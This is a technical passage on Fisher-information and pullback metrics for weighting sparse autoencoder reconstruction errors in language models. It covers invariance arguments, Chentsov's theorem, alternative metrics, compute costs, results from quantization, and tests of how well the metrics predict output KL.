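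One reply is that nobody alters real models this way, and that a model's coordinates are not arbitrary. The normalisation before each attention or MLP component uses Euclidean length. Changing the model's ordinary weights could compensate for a rotation of the residual stream, but not for a stretch by a factor of 30, which the engineer would have to undo with an extra operation before every normalisation step. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also discourages a model from relying on a direction in which its activations are tiny, because later layers would need large weights to read it. This should produce at least a loose connection between length and importance.

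*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* compares ten independently trained models by testing whether they order the same pairs of texts similarly from near to far. Distances between middle-layer activations gave a mean rank agreement of 0.62. Artificially stretching the activations without changing the models' behaviour steadily reduced this agreement, which is some evidence that the original coordinates contain structure that training produces repeatedly. Distances between the models' output distributions agreed better, at 0.88, and the stretches did not affect them.

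The invariance argument shows that a model's behaviour doesn't establish squared error as the right measure. Squared error may still work well in the models people actually train, depending on how close G is to a multiple of the identity matrix, which researchers can measure.

The invariance is also easy to lose by accident. Steering methods need to invert G, which is impossible when some directions have zero length under G, so researchers usually add a small multiple of the identity and invert G + αI instead. The identity is the Euclidean metric, so adding it makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* tests this on Pythia-410M. When the added matrix was transformed along with G, the steering direction stayed the same to about twelve decimal places. When a fresh identity matrix replaced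 it, the direction changed by a median of 123% of its length. A training loss that added a little squared error to the Fisher term would also depend on the coordinates.

### Chentsov's theorem

The engineer's change of coordinates doesn't affect the predictions, so any measure of distance between predictions is invariant under it when pulled back through the Jacobian. This invariance therefore doesn't explain why H should be the Fisher matrix. The usual argument for Fisher is a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov.

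Under the Fisher metric, a small change u(v) in the probabilities p(v) has squared length Σᵥ u(v)²/p(v), which equals ΔᵀHΔ. Suppose the model gives "six" a probability of 0.40, and an error raises it by 0.10. This adds 0.10²/0.40 = 0.025 to the sum. Suppose a biased coin toss then splits "six" into two outcomes, with 70% of its probability going to one and 30% to the other. The toss is independent of the model, so the split adds no information about the text or the error. The probabilities are now 0.28 and 0.12, the changes are 0.07 and 0.03, and the contribution is still 0.07²/0.28 + 0.03²/0.12 = 0.025. A plain sum of squared changes would have fallen from 0.0100 to 0.0058.

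Chentsov's theorem says that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric that doesn't change under such splits. A Riemannian metric assigns lengths to small changes by a quadratic formula that varies smoothly from point to point. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) restates the theorem in terms of these splits. The other common version uses sufficient statistics, which are summaries of data that lose no information about the distribution the data came from. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) states the theorem precisely for finite sets of outcomes, such as a vocabulary.

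The proof starts at the uniform distribution, where all outcomes are alike, and this symmetry fixes the metric up to a constant. Any distribution with rational probabilities can be split into equally likely outcomes. For example, outcomes with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 can be split into two and three outcomes of probability 0.2 each. Invariance therefore fixes the metric for these distributions too, and continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities.

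The conclusion depends on which invariance we require. *Invariant metric under deformed Markov embeddings with overlapped supports* (2019) changes which splits are allowed and finds that the invariant metric is then unique only under extra conditions. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) argues that some versions of the theorem require too much invariance for exponential families. The softmax distributions of a language model are one such family.

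The theorem also leaves several questions about scoring an SAE unanswered. It covers only infinitesimal changes, so it doesn't settle how to measure large errors. KL, reversed KL and squared Hellinger distance all reduce to the Fisher metric for small errors, apart from a constant factor, but they can disagree about large ones. The theorem also doesn't account for the meanings of words. Moving probability from "six" to "6" counts as much as moving it from "six" to an equally likely "dawn", although most readers would consider the first change harmless. Finally, the theorem doesn't determine which distribution to use as the output.

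### Other ways to weight the directions

Several alternatives to G also take account of the output, but weight the tokens differently. Suppose a model gives "noon" a probability of 0.90, "six" 0.09 and "dawn" 0.01. The table lists the squared length that each metric assigns, by its local formula, when one or more logits rise by 1. (The Fisher cost is half the figure in the last column.)

| Logits that rise | Logit metric | Causal inner product | Euclidean on probabilities | Angular | Fisher |
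|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "noon" only | 1 | 0.22 | 0.0147 | 0.0099 | 0.090 |
| "dawn" only | 1 | 0.22 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

The logit metric is UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix. It adds up the squared changes in the logits, including changes that the softmax cancels, and does not depend on the current prediction. *Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) applies this metric to the residual stream at every layer of Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b to measure how sharply activations change direction from layer to layer. The metric takes little compute because the matrix is the same for every text and needs no Jacobian. But it treats an activation in the middle of the network as if it went straight to the unembedding, so it leaves out the effect of the later layers.

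The causal inner product, from earlier work by Park and other researchers, is meant to make "causally separable" concepts perpendicular. These are concepts that can vary independently, such as a noun's gender and its language. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that Park and colleagues' concrete version uses Σ, the covariance of the unembedding vectors when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Equivalently, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) multiplies each unembedding vector by Σ^(−½) and then uses ordinary dot products. To keep the logits the same, activations must be multiplied by Σ^(½), as in the pair of transformations in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). The squared length of a change Δ in the final activation is then ΔᵀΣΔ.

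This is the Fisher formula with a uniform prediction in place of the real one. The causal inner product correctly ignores an equal shift in all the logits, but it treats a change to a token with almost no probability like a change to the most likely token. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that it doesn't depend on the input. Park and colleagues now criticise their own earlier approach because two logits can keep the same difference while the probabilities of both tokens collapse. In a different application, *Concepts Whisper* (2026) used the main directions of Σ to map activations from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it found no measurable benefit over directions with a matched spectrum.

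The Euclidean and angular pullbacks do use the current probabilities. The Euclidean one adds up the squared changes in probability without dividing by p(v), so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. The angular one measures the angle between the old and new lists of probabilities. In the table, both make the change to "noon" about 80 times as large as the change to "dawn", compared with about 9 times for Fisher. Cavanagh and colleagues note that only the Fisher version matches KL for small changes.

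They compared all three on 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, each with 50 rewordings that changed a single token. For each message, they ranked the rewordings by how far they moved the prompt's input embeddings and by how much they changed the model's next-token prediction, measured by a symmetric version of KL. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average rank correlation was 0.21 for ordinary Euclidean distance and 0.84 for Fisher distance along the straight path. The Euclidean and angular pullbacks also did much better than distances that ignore the model, and Fisher did best in all but one comparison. Fisher had an advantage because the target was a form of KL. Most of the improvement probably came from including the Jacobian at all.

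Whitening, a different kind of alternative, measures an error as δᵀC⁻¹δ, where C is the covariance of the activations, so an error counts for more in a direction where activations vary little. Whitening is also unaffected by the engineer's change of coordinates, because C changes along with δ, so invariance alone doesn't single out G. But whitening reflects how activations vary, not how they affect the output. If h₁ in the two-token example typically varies by 1 and h₂ by 0.1, whitening makes the error (0, 0.2) count 100 times as much as (0.2, 0), although it does 900 times less damage. We can't tell from C whether a direction with little variance is one the model barely uses or one that holds a rare but decisive signal.

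### What counts as the output?

So far the output has been the prediction of one token, but at every layer before the last, attention can also carry information from an activation to later tokens. In "Anna lent Ben her car, so he thanked", the activation at "Anna" may have little influence on the next word, "lent", and a lot of influence on the word after "thanked". An SAE that lost Anna's name could therefore have a Fisher cost near zero at "Anna" and still ruin the prediction after "thanked".

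Suppose the two-token example has a third coordinate, h₃, which has no effect on the next token but shifts the logit gap of one later prediction by 2h₃. A reconstruction that is off by (0, 0, 0.2) has zero Fisher-weighted error for the next token. If the later prediction is also evenly split, the Fisher-weighted error there is ½ × 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.02, nearly half that of the worst error in the earlier table.

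The remedy is to add up the costs at every position from the current token t onwards:

G_seq = Σ_{s ≥ t} J_sᵀ H_s J_s

Here J_s describes how an error at token t changes the final activation at token s, and H_s is the output Fisher matrix at token s. For a fixed text, this sum approximates the total KL over all the predictions that follow. Averaged over texts generated by the model, it approximates the KL between the original and altered distributions over whole continuations.

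Most published work measures a narrower effect. Wang and colleagues measure the effect on the next token. Cavanagh and colleagues let the error affect any token in the user's message, which does involve attention, but they measure only the first token of the reply. In their models, the final activation has no more coordinates than one token's embedding, so for a ten-token message at least 90% of the directions have zero measured effect. Some of those directions may well matter to the rest of the reply, since a chatbot could begin with "I" whether it was about to block a card or refuse to.

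However, the model doesn't always use the information an activation carries about later tokens. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) analyses how much a final activation reveals about tokens beyond the next one. Some methods for speeding up text generation use this extra information to draft several tokens at once. In ordinary generation, the computation for later tokens doesn't use the final activation, so removing the extra information there would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and a distance of zero would be correct. Earlier in the network, a distance of zero for the same loss could be a serious mistake, because later tokens can use those activations through attention.

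The usual patching test for an SAE replaces the activations of all tokens at once, so errors at two tokens can reinforce each other or cancel out when a later token attends to both. A metric that accounts for this would need a block for every pair of tokens, because adding up the separate effects of each token's error leaves out these interactions. Measuring KL at every position after patching includes them automatically.

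### How uneven is the metric in real models?

If G were close to a multiple of the identity, squared error would be nearly as good and much simpler. We can check this from the eigenvalues of G, which are all equal when G is a multiple of the identity. Each eigenvalue is the squared length that G gives to a unit step along one of its perpendicular eigenvectors.

Much of the unevenness is already present in H, before any layers come between the error and the output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* reports that the eigenvalues of H fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, at least from the 2nd to the 80th, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On natural text, the five largest make up 55% of the total. This pattern arises largely because a prediction usually has a few likely tokens and a long tail of unlikely ones.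 Each token v contributes p(v)‖w_v − w̄‖² to the total, and sorting these contributions predicted the eigenvalues from the 8th to the 32nd to within a typical factor of 1.15 to 1.23 in nine models from five families.

The layers in between can make things more uneven. If A_ℓ is the Jacobian of a single layer, the metrics on either side of it are related by

G(ℓ) = A_ℓᵀ G(ℓ+1) A_ℓ

so each layer's stretching adds to that of the layers after it. Wang and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on how uneven G can be at each layer. The limit doesn't force G to become more uneven, since one layer's stretching can undo another's.

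They also measured G in three models, and the table gives medians over different texts. To compute effective rank, they divide G's eigenvalues by their sum, take the entropy of the result, and exponentiate it. It would be 20 if 20 directions shared all the weight equally. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

| Model (dimensions) | Layer | Effective rank | Share of dimensions | Condition number |
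|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (768) | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 95,000,000 |
| | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 71,000,000 |
| | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 50,000,000 |
| | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 49,000,000 |
| Llama-3-8B (4,096) | 8 | 4.3 | 0.10% | 12,000 |
| | 16 | 5.6 | 0.14% | 4,000 |
| | 24 | 4.5 | 0.11% | 3,900 |
| Qwen3-8B (4,096) | 6 | 3.2 | 0.08% | 120,000 |
| | 18 | 4.5 | 0.11% | 18,000 |
| | 27 | 6.1 | 0.15% | 2,900 |

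The GPT-2 figures use the full matrix and are the most reliable. They imply that, at layer 3, a small error along the most sensitive direction changes the output at least 42 times as much as the average random error of the same length. At layer 11, it changes the output at least 6 times as much. The SAE errors that Gurnee tested in the same model changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same length. If the quadratic formula holds for errors of that length, SAE errors lie partly in sensitive directions but are far from the worst errors possible.

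The figures for the two larger models need more caution because Wang and colleagues approximated G with its 50 strongest directions and about a thousand likely tokens. This capped the effective rank at 50 and left the weakest directions out of the condition numbers, so the drop from GPT-2 to the larger models is partly a result of the method. But effective ranks of 3 to 6 are well below 50, which suggests that a few directions do dominate.

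Wang and colleagues also report that the closest multiple of the identity differs from G by more than 97% in GPT-2. This figure is less decisive than it sounds, because it would already be 95% if a tenth of the directions mattered equally and the rest not at all. The condition numbers can also mislead, since they depend on the single least sensitive direction. The effective rank is a better summary than either measure.

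These measurements each describe G for a single text. An SAE uses the same dictionary for every text, and a direction that barely affects the output in one sentence may strongly affect it in another. An average of G over many texts would usually be less uneven than the figures in the table, so the case for one fixed set of weights is weaker than the case for recomputing them at every token.

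## How are output-sensitive metrics computed, and what do they cost?

Most uses of the metric G require only the size of particular errors as measured by G, or the product of G with particular vectors. Both can be recomputed at every token with a small number of partial passes, which run only the layers after the activation. Writing out the whole matrix at every token would take much more computation.

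### The full matrix

For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3-8B, G has about 16.8 million entries. Storing it in 16-bit numbers takes about 34 MB per token, or 34 TB for a million tokens. The Jacobian J is the same size, and building it takes 4,096 partial passes, one per coordinate. Apart from rounding, the only remaining error comes from the quadratic approximation itself.

Wang and colleagues computed full matrices for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates. Even at that size, they kept only the 5,000 most likely tokens in H and needed 16 GB of GPU memory. Steering one prompt towards one concept at one layer took about three minutes on GPT-2 Small. It took about a minute and a half on Llama-3-8B, which is more than 60 times larger, using the approximation described below. Much of the difference probably comes from recomputing the GPT-2 matrix at each of 30 steps.

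### Scoring one error

The Fisher cost of one error δ doesn't require a matrix, because it is half the variance of the logit changes under the model's own prediction. To first order, the error changes the logit of token v by a_v = w_v·Jδ, so

δᵀGδ = Σᵥ p(v)(a_v − ā)², where ā = Σᵥ p(v)a_v

The only new quantity is Jδ, a Jacobian–vector product. Automatic differentiation can compute it in one partial forward pass by carrying the derivative in the direction δ through every operation.

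Suppose again that the model gives "noon" a probability of 0.40, "six" 0.40 and "dawn" 0.20, and that an error changes their logits by +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Weighted by these probabilities, the average change is 0.1 and the variance is 0.14. The Fisher estimate of the KL divergence is half the variance, or 0.070, and the exact KL is 0.066.

In practice, this type of differentiation often conflicts with the optimised code that large models use for attention and normalisation. Wang and colleagues therefore used two ordinary partial passes and a finite difference, where f stands for the remaining layers:

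Jδ ≈ ( f(h + εδ) − f(h − εδ) ) / 2ε

Here ε is set to 0.0001. The error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to ε², but rounding becomes a problem if ε is too small. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so it would lose most of a change this small.

An ordinary patched forward pass is simpler than either method. It takes one partial pass, needs no derivatives and gives the exact KL, even for errors too large for the quadratic formula. This makes it the better choice for measuring how much damage one particular reconstruction does.

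### When a metric is worth computing

A metric saves computation when a researcher has many errors to score at the same activation. Once the researcher has approximated G with 50 vectors, scoring each further error takes 50 dot products, or about 200,000 multiplications. A partial pass through half of Llama-3-8B takes roughly 3.5 billion. The saving would matter when estimating the effect of removing each feature in a large dictionary.

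A metric can also divide the damage among directions. If the error is a sum of dictionary directions, δ = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ, then the share of direction i is

shareᵢ = ½ cᵢ dᵢᵀGδ

These shares add up to the Fisher cost. Computing Gδ = Jᵀ(H(Jδ)) takes one Jacobian–vector product and one backward pass, which multiplies a vector by Jᵀ. The result gives the shares of every direction in the dictionary. In the two-token example, where the logit gap was 3h₁ + 0.1h₂ and the two tokens were equally likely, the error (0.1, −1) has a Fisher cost of 0.005. The first coordinate's share is 0.0075 and the second's is −0.0025, because the second coordinate's error offsets part of the first's effect on the logit gap. Patching in each part separately would give two positive numbers that don't add up to the total.

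Some problems require searching over all possible directions, such as finding the change that has a desired effect while disturbing other predictions the least. Patching can test candidates one at a time, but a researcher can use G to solve for the best one directly. For a fixed set of active features, a similar but much smaller calculation gives the feature strengths with the lowest Fisher-weighted error.

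### Sampling tokens from the model

Backward passes provide another estimate of the variance. The gradient of token y's log-probability with respect to the activation is

g_y = ∇ₕ ln p(y) = Jᵀ(w_y − w̄)

The dot product δ·g_y therefore equals a_y − ā, the difference between y's logit change and the average. If y comes from the model's own prediction, the average square of this difference is the variance:

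δᵀGδ = E[ (δ·g_y)² ], with y drawn from p

In the example above, the squares are 0.16 for "noon", 0.01 for "six" and 0.36 for "dawn". Their average, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is 0.14, as before.

The gradients don't depend on the error δ, so a researcher can save them and score any number of errors with them later. Each gradient takes up 8 KB at width 4,096, and scoring each new error takes one dot product per gradient.

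A single backward pass can also cover a whole text and every layer. The researcher draws one token at each position, adds up the log-probabilities of the drawn tokens and differentiates the sum. The drawn tokens are used only as targets, so the model still reads the original text. *G²PTQ* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, points out that the gradient at one token then contains contributions from that token's prediction and all later ones. Because the draws are independent and each contribution averages to zero, the cross terms in the squared dot product of δ and this gradient also average to zero. The squared dot product is therefore an unbiased estimate of δᵀG_seqδ, which includes the effects on later predictions that the next-token metric leaves out.

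The drawback is noise. In the three-word example, about 85 draws would bring the typical error of the estimate down to 10%. With two tokens at probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it would take about 1,700, because nearly all of the variance comes from the rare draws of the unlikely token. Starting the backward pass from a random mixture of tokens, instead of a single token, reduces the noise:

u = Σᵥ √p(v) sᵥ (w_v − w̄), with each sᵥ drawn from a standard normal distribution

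The covariance of u is H, so Jᵀu can replace g_y. About 200 passes then give a typical error of 10% for any prediction. For an average over a large dataset, one draw per token is usually enough because the noise averages out.

### The "empirical Fisher" and its bias

Many researchers use the token that came next in the text instead of sampling one from the model, which is convenient because training code already computes the gradient of the loss on that token. Machine-learning papers usually call the result the "empirical Fisher", but *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that it is not a sampled estimate of the Fisher matrix. The tokens come from the text's distribution instead of the model's, so the two matrices agree on average only if the distributions match.

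Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and the only other token 0.05, and an error changes the gap between their logits by t. The true variance is 0.0475t².

| How often the unlikely token comes next | Average of (δ·g_y)² | Relative to the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time, as the model predicts | 0.0475t² | correct |
| 15% of the time | 0.1375t² | 2.9 times too large |
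| Never | 0.0025t² | 19 times too small |

A model that has memorised a text is in the last situation. The empirical Fisher would make errors on that text look almost harmless, only because the model predicts it so well. Kunstner and colleagues describe the same problem for models that fit their training data perfectly, where the empirical Fisher goes to zero even though the true Fisher doesn't.

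Good model performance doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher either. In one of Kunstner and colleagues' simple classification problems, the match was good for a model with 73% accuracy whose assumptions held, but poor for models with at least 85% accuracy whose assumptions failed. Their examples involve training small models, and the bias may be modest for a base language model on ordinary web text, where predictions are fairly well calibrated on average. There is still little reason to accept the bias, since sampling one token from the model gives an unbiased estimate with the same amount of compute. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also describes the empirical Fisher as much less useful for measuring curvature, although it has approximately the same independence from the choice of coordinates.

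The "sensitivity-weighted distortion" that mongoobi proposed in February 2026 is of this type. It is the average of (g·δ)², where g is the gradient of the ordinary loss and δ is the SAE's error. It was meant as a quick substitute for the pullback metric. The post describes a plan to compare it with R² as a predictor of patched loss, but reports no results. Computing the gradient with a sampled next token instead of the actual one would remove the bias and take no longer.

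The terminology is inconsistent, so it helps to check where the tokens come from. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher. In *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization*, Toftrup, Federici and colleagues (2026) use "empirical" for a matrix they estimate from sampled tokens.

### A compact approximation for 8B models

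Wang and colleagues needed to solve for steering directions in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where the full matrix was out of reach. Their method, FishBack, never forms G but repeatedly multiplies it by vectors. To compute Gv, it

1. estimates Jv from two partial forward passes, using the finite difference above;
2. multiplies the result by H, keeping only the 1,000 most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1;
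3. multiplies by Jᵀ with one partial backward pass.

To find the strongest directions of G, the method multiplies G by 70 random vectors. The results lean towards the directions that G stretches most. The method turns these results into 70 perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q, and multiplies G by each of them. It uses the products to form a 70 × 70 matrix, QᵀGQ, whose eigenvectors are easy to compute, and keeps the top 50 directions. Stored as 16-bit numbers, these directions take up about 0.4 MB, compared with 34 MB for the full matrix.

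The decomposition uses 140 products with G, which Wang and colleagues count as roughly 280 partial forward passes. That figure appears to leave out the 140 backward passes. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward one, the total is closer to 420.

Steering then takes 30 steps. FishBack updates H at each step but reuses the Jacobian from the starting point, so each step adds only about two partial passes. Recomputing the Jacobian every time took about 30 times more compute and, according to the paper, was less accurate, because noise in the new estimates caused more error than drift from the old Jacobian. This suggests the rank-50 estimate is fairly noisy.

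An appendix describes checks on each part of the approximation. The finite differences were reproducible, the eigenvalues were stable when the number of tokens changed, and 50 directions were well above the effective rank. The appendix gives no error figures and no comparison with an exact G at this scale. The argument about rank is also partly circular, since the effective ranks for the 8B models were computed from the same 50 directions.

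Keeping 1,000 tokens may work less well on ordinary text. In FishBack's prompts, the three most likely tokens were all forms of the target verbs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. On more varied prompts, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* found that the top 512 tokens held only about 90% of the probability on average. In 94% of cases, even 1,024 tokens held less than 99%. The missing tokens had little effect on the 2nd to 80th eigenvalues of H, so the loss is probably mostly in weaker directions. But the truncated metric does not measure any error that affects only the tokens it leaves out.

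The truncation also saves fairly little compute. For a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, using all 128,000 or so tokens in step 2 would increase the compute for each product by roughly a tenth.

### Solving for the best direction

To find the activation change that moves some quantity with the least disturbance, a researcher takes the gradient q of that quantity and solves

(G + αI)x = q

The added term αI, which makes G invertible, is called damping. It makes the solver treat all directions with eigenvalues far below α as about equally sensitive. More damping makes the solution less affected by errors in G but moves it further from the true optimum. Scoring an error needs no damping because it doesn't require inverting G.

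Conjugate gradients is a standard method for solving such equations using only products with G, one per iteration. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* limits the number of iterations by setting α to a fixed fraction c of G's largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of G + αI then differ by a factor of at most

κ = (1 + c)/c

Each iteration multiplies the error by at most (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), apart from a constant factor at the start. For c = 0.01, κ is 101, so the error falls by at least 18% per iteration. It takes at most 85 iterations to reduce the residual, the remaining difference between the two sides of the equation, to a millionth of its original size. This bound doesn't depend on the model's width, although each product takes more compute in a larger model.

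The bound depends heavily on the damping and rises to about 960 iterations when c = 0.0001. It also assumes exact arithmetic. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, solutions computed in bfloat16 had cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.54 (ignoring sign) with solutions computed in 32-bit precision. Low precision can therefore make the solution inaccurate even if it is adequate for running the model.

At c = 0.01, conjugate gradients uses the full vocabulary and still needs fewer products than FishBack's decomposition. But each new q requires a new solve, while FishBack's 50 directions can be reused for any number of objectives and errors. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* also uses a reusable method, which runs one backward pass for each of the most likely tokens and stores the results as the columns of a matrix M. Then G ≈ MMᵀ, the estimated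 effect of an error δ on the output is ½‖Mᵀδ‖², and each solve involves only a small matrix with one row and column per token. For models up to 1,024 coordinates wide, the paper found that forming the truncated matrices explicitly was the fastest way to get all the eigenvalues.

### Cheaper forms and what they discard

All of these methods have to start again at each new activation. A single average over a dataset is much cheaper to use:

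Ḡ = average of g gᵀ, with one sampled gradient g per token

Storing the averaged matrix Ḡ takes about 34 MB for a whole layer. Since δᵀḠδ = ‖Ḡ^½δ‖², where δ is the reconstruction error, a researcher could multiply every activation by Ḡ^½ and then train or score an SAE with ordinary squared error. But the average ignores how the importance of each direction changes with context.

A diagonal metric stores only the d entries Gᵢᵢ, which take 8 KB, and discards every interaction between coordinates. In the two-token example, its penalty for the harmless error (0.1, −3) is 0.0225, half its penalty for the error (0.2, 0). Rotating the activation space also changes the result, which is a serious weakness in the residual stream, where single coordinates rarely mean anything.

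Kronecker-factored metrics are a compromise for whole sequences. A full metric for 2,048 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each would include every interaction between tokens and take up about 140 TB. A Kronecker factorisation replaces it with one matrix for tokens and one for coordinates, and multiplies their entries to get each weight. The two together need about 42 MB. Toftrup and colleagues found that the token matrix was mostly diagonal, so in one step of their method they kept only its diagonal. The cost of a set of errors then becomes

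½ Σ_t α_t δ_tᵀFδ_t

where α_t is the weight of token t and F is one matrix for all tokens. Some tokens can count for more than others, but the relative importance of directions is the same at each token. For a single sampled backward pass, the factorisation is exact if the gradients at all tokens lie along the same line.

The method for fitting the two factors also matters. In *WaterKron and FlipFlop Hessian*, Birnick and Saab (2026) derive a "mismatch factor" that measures the extra damage from using the factored matrix instead of the full one. They minimise it by fitting one factor while holding the other fixed, then switching. In their compression experiments, this consistently gave a lower KL than simpler ways of choosing the factors, with the same amount of storage.

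The cheapest option is the fixed matrix UᵀU that Manson used, which needs no passes through the model at all.

### What model compression shows about the trade-offs

The best measurements of how well these approximations work come from model compression. Quantization rounds a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, so that they can be stored in very few bits. Each rounding changes a layer's output, and the standard method, GPTQ, rounds in a way that keeps the squared change small. *FastKron* (2026) points out that GPTQ's formula contains an identity matrix, which treats all output coordinates alike. According to *KronQ* (2026), the sensitivities of these coordinates actually vary by orders of magnitude.

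Compression researchers rely on Kronecker factors because they usually apply the Fisher matrix to weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its Fisher matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. *OptRot* (2025) calls the full matrix intractable even for a single layer. An activation metric for one token is far smaller, but unlike the weights, it changes from token to token.

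Toftrup and colleagues' method is the closest to the SAE problem because it weights errors in a layer's output, whether those errors come from rounding the weights or the activations. They quantized layers of Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits and compared several error measures with the KL divergence at the model's output. Squared error correlated only weakly with KL, while the Fisher-weighted error correlated more strongly. The Kronecker version kept most of that advantage.

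They then compressed four models twice, once with their full method and once with GPTQ's weighting in place of the Fisher weighting. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Uncompressed | Squared error | Fisher-weighted error | Reduction in damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.16 | 16.83 | 16.05 | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 7.37 | 7.06 | 25% |
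| Ministral 8B | 6.97 | 7.83 | 7.69 | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.73 | 10.42 | 10.43 | none |

The last column shows the share of the rise in perplexity that the Fisher weighting removed. The gains are useful but modest, and there is no gain for Qwen3 8B. Two other parts of the method, a change of coordinates before rounding and a limit on extreme activations, had a larger effect.

The benefit of Fisher weighting also depends on the errors being weighted. In another test on Llama 3.2 1B, Toftrup and colleagues rounded only the weights, in blocks of 32, and Fisher weighting cut the rise in perplexity from 0.95 to 0.48. When they first applied a Hadamard transform, which spreads large values over many coordinates, Fisher weighting cut the rise only from 0.53 to 0.40. In both cases their factorisation did no better than an earlier one that also used gradients, so having some sensitivity information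 mattered more than the choice between the two.

Most of the extra computation goes into estimating the metric. Toftrup and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens of text for calibration, and the backward passes made this step slower and more memory-intensive than in methods without gradients. Once a factored metric is available, *FastKron* can use it with the same computational complexity as GPTQ.

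Weighting errors by output sensitivity doesn't always change the solution. In *KronQ*, the output sensitivities cancel out of the formula for updating the weights. This can happen when a method corrects each output separately, because the best correction for one output doesn't depend on how much the others matter. But an SAE has a limited number of active features to share among all directions, so the weighting can affect which directions it reconstructs well. SAE errors also differ from rounding errors, so the percentages above may not apply to SAEs.

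### Costs compared

The figures below are for an activation with 4,096 coordinates and 16-bit storage. Every method except the patched pass also has the quadratic formula's error.

| Method | Cost | Further error | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched forward pass | 1 partial pass per error | None; gives the exact KL | Scoring particular reconstructions |
| Full G | 4,096 partial passes and 34 MB per token | Rounding | Small models; complete spectra |
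| Variance of logit changes | 1 or 2 partial passes per error | Rounding or finite differences | Checking the quadratic formula against the exact KL |
| Sampled gradients | 1 backward pass per draw, for all tokens and layers; 8 KB per gradient | Noise, especially for confident predictions | Many errors; averages over a dataset |
| Empirical Fisher | 1 backward pass; 8 KB per gradient | Bias where the text doesn't follow the model's predictions | Rough checks with gradients saved from training |
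| 50 strongest directions | 280 forward and 140 backward passes; 0.4 MB per token | Loses weak directions and unlikely tokens | Many errors or objectives at one activation |
| Conjugate gradients | Up to 85 products with G per objective, for c = 0.01 | Damping; sensitive to low precision | Finding one best direction |
| Dataset average or Kronecker factors | Backward passes over a calibration set; about 34 MB per layer, plus any token weights | Ignores how important directions change with context | Training or scoring on millions of tokens |
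| Diagonal | The same passes; 8 KB per layer | Ignores interactions; depends on coordinates | Rough screening where single coordinates are meaningful |
| Unembedding only (UᵀU) | No passes; 34 MB per model | Ignores later layers and the current prediction | Quick comparisons close to the final layer |

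## How well do these metrics predict changes in behaviour?

The Fisher cost is a good guide to behaviour only if it predicts the KL divergence that an error causes, and if KL predicts the changes people care about, such as whether a model refuses a request or solves a problem. Tests with small changes strongly support the first condition, but SAE errors are often much longer than the changes tested. Whether the second condition holds depends on what "behaviour" means, because KL is a decent guide to how often a model's answers change but a poor guide to whether they get better or worse.

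### Small changes and single features

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* directly tests the first link in 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment made small changes to activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, then compared the measured KL with the Fisher cost, which was computed beforehand without any fitted constant. Across 99 comparisons, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

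The mathematics more or less guarantees this result, since the Fisher cost must become accurate as the change shrinks. A large disagreement would have pointed to a coding mistake or rounding. The test is good evidence that researchers can compute G correctly in real models, but little evidence of how large an error can be before the formula becomes inaccurate.

A second experiment in the same paper is more demanding, because the SAE determines the size of each change. It ran 303 ablations, each setting one active feature to zero, in a TopK SAE with 32 active features per token at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. The rank correlations with KL, given earlier, were 0.997 for the Fisher cost and 0.896 for activation magnitude.

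If the dictionary directions have length 1, as they do in most SAEs, a feature's activation magnitude equals the length of the change from removing it, so squared error would also score 0.896. Squared error did well here, and the Fisher cost fixed most of the rankings it got wrong. But a rank correlation ignores errors of scale, so Fisher costs that were all half the true KL would still score 1. The ablations also cover only 57 features at one layer of one small model.

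The same ablations provide some evidence about more specific behaviour. The experiment used separate texts to choose tokens that the features were expected to affect, then measured what share of the total change in probabilities fell on those tokens when a feature was removed. This share is high for a feature that affects the chosen tokens and little else. The squared first-order effect on the chosen tokens, divided by the Fisher cost, had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the measured share. The correlation was 0.506 for attribution patching, a standard method that multiplies a gradient by the change in activation. Attribution patching was still better at predicting the raw size of the effect, so the ratio is more useful for finding selective features than strong ones.

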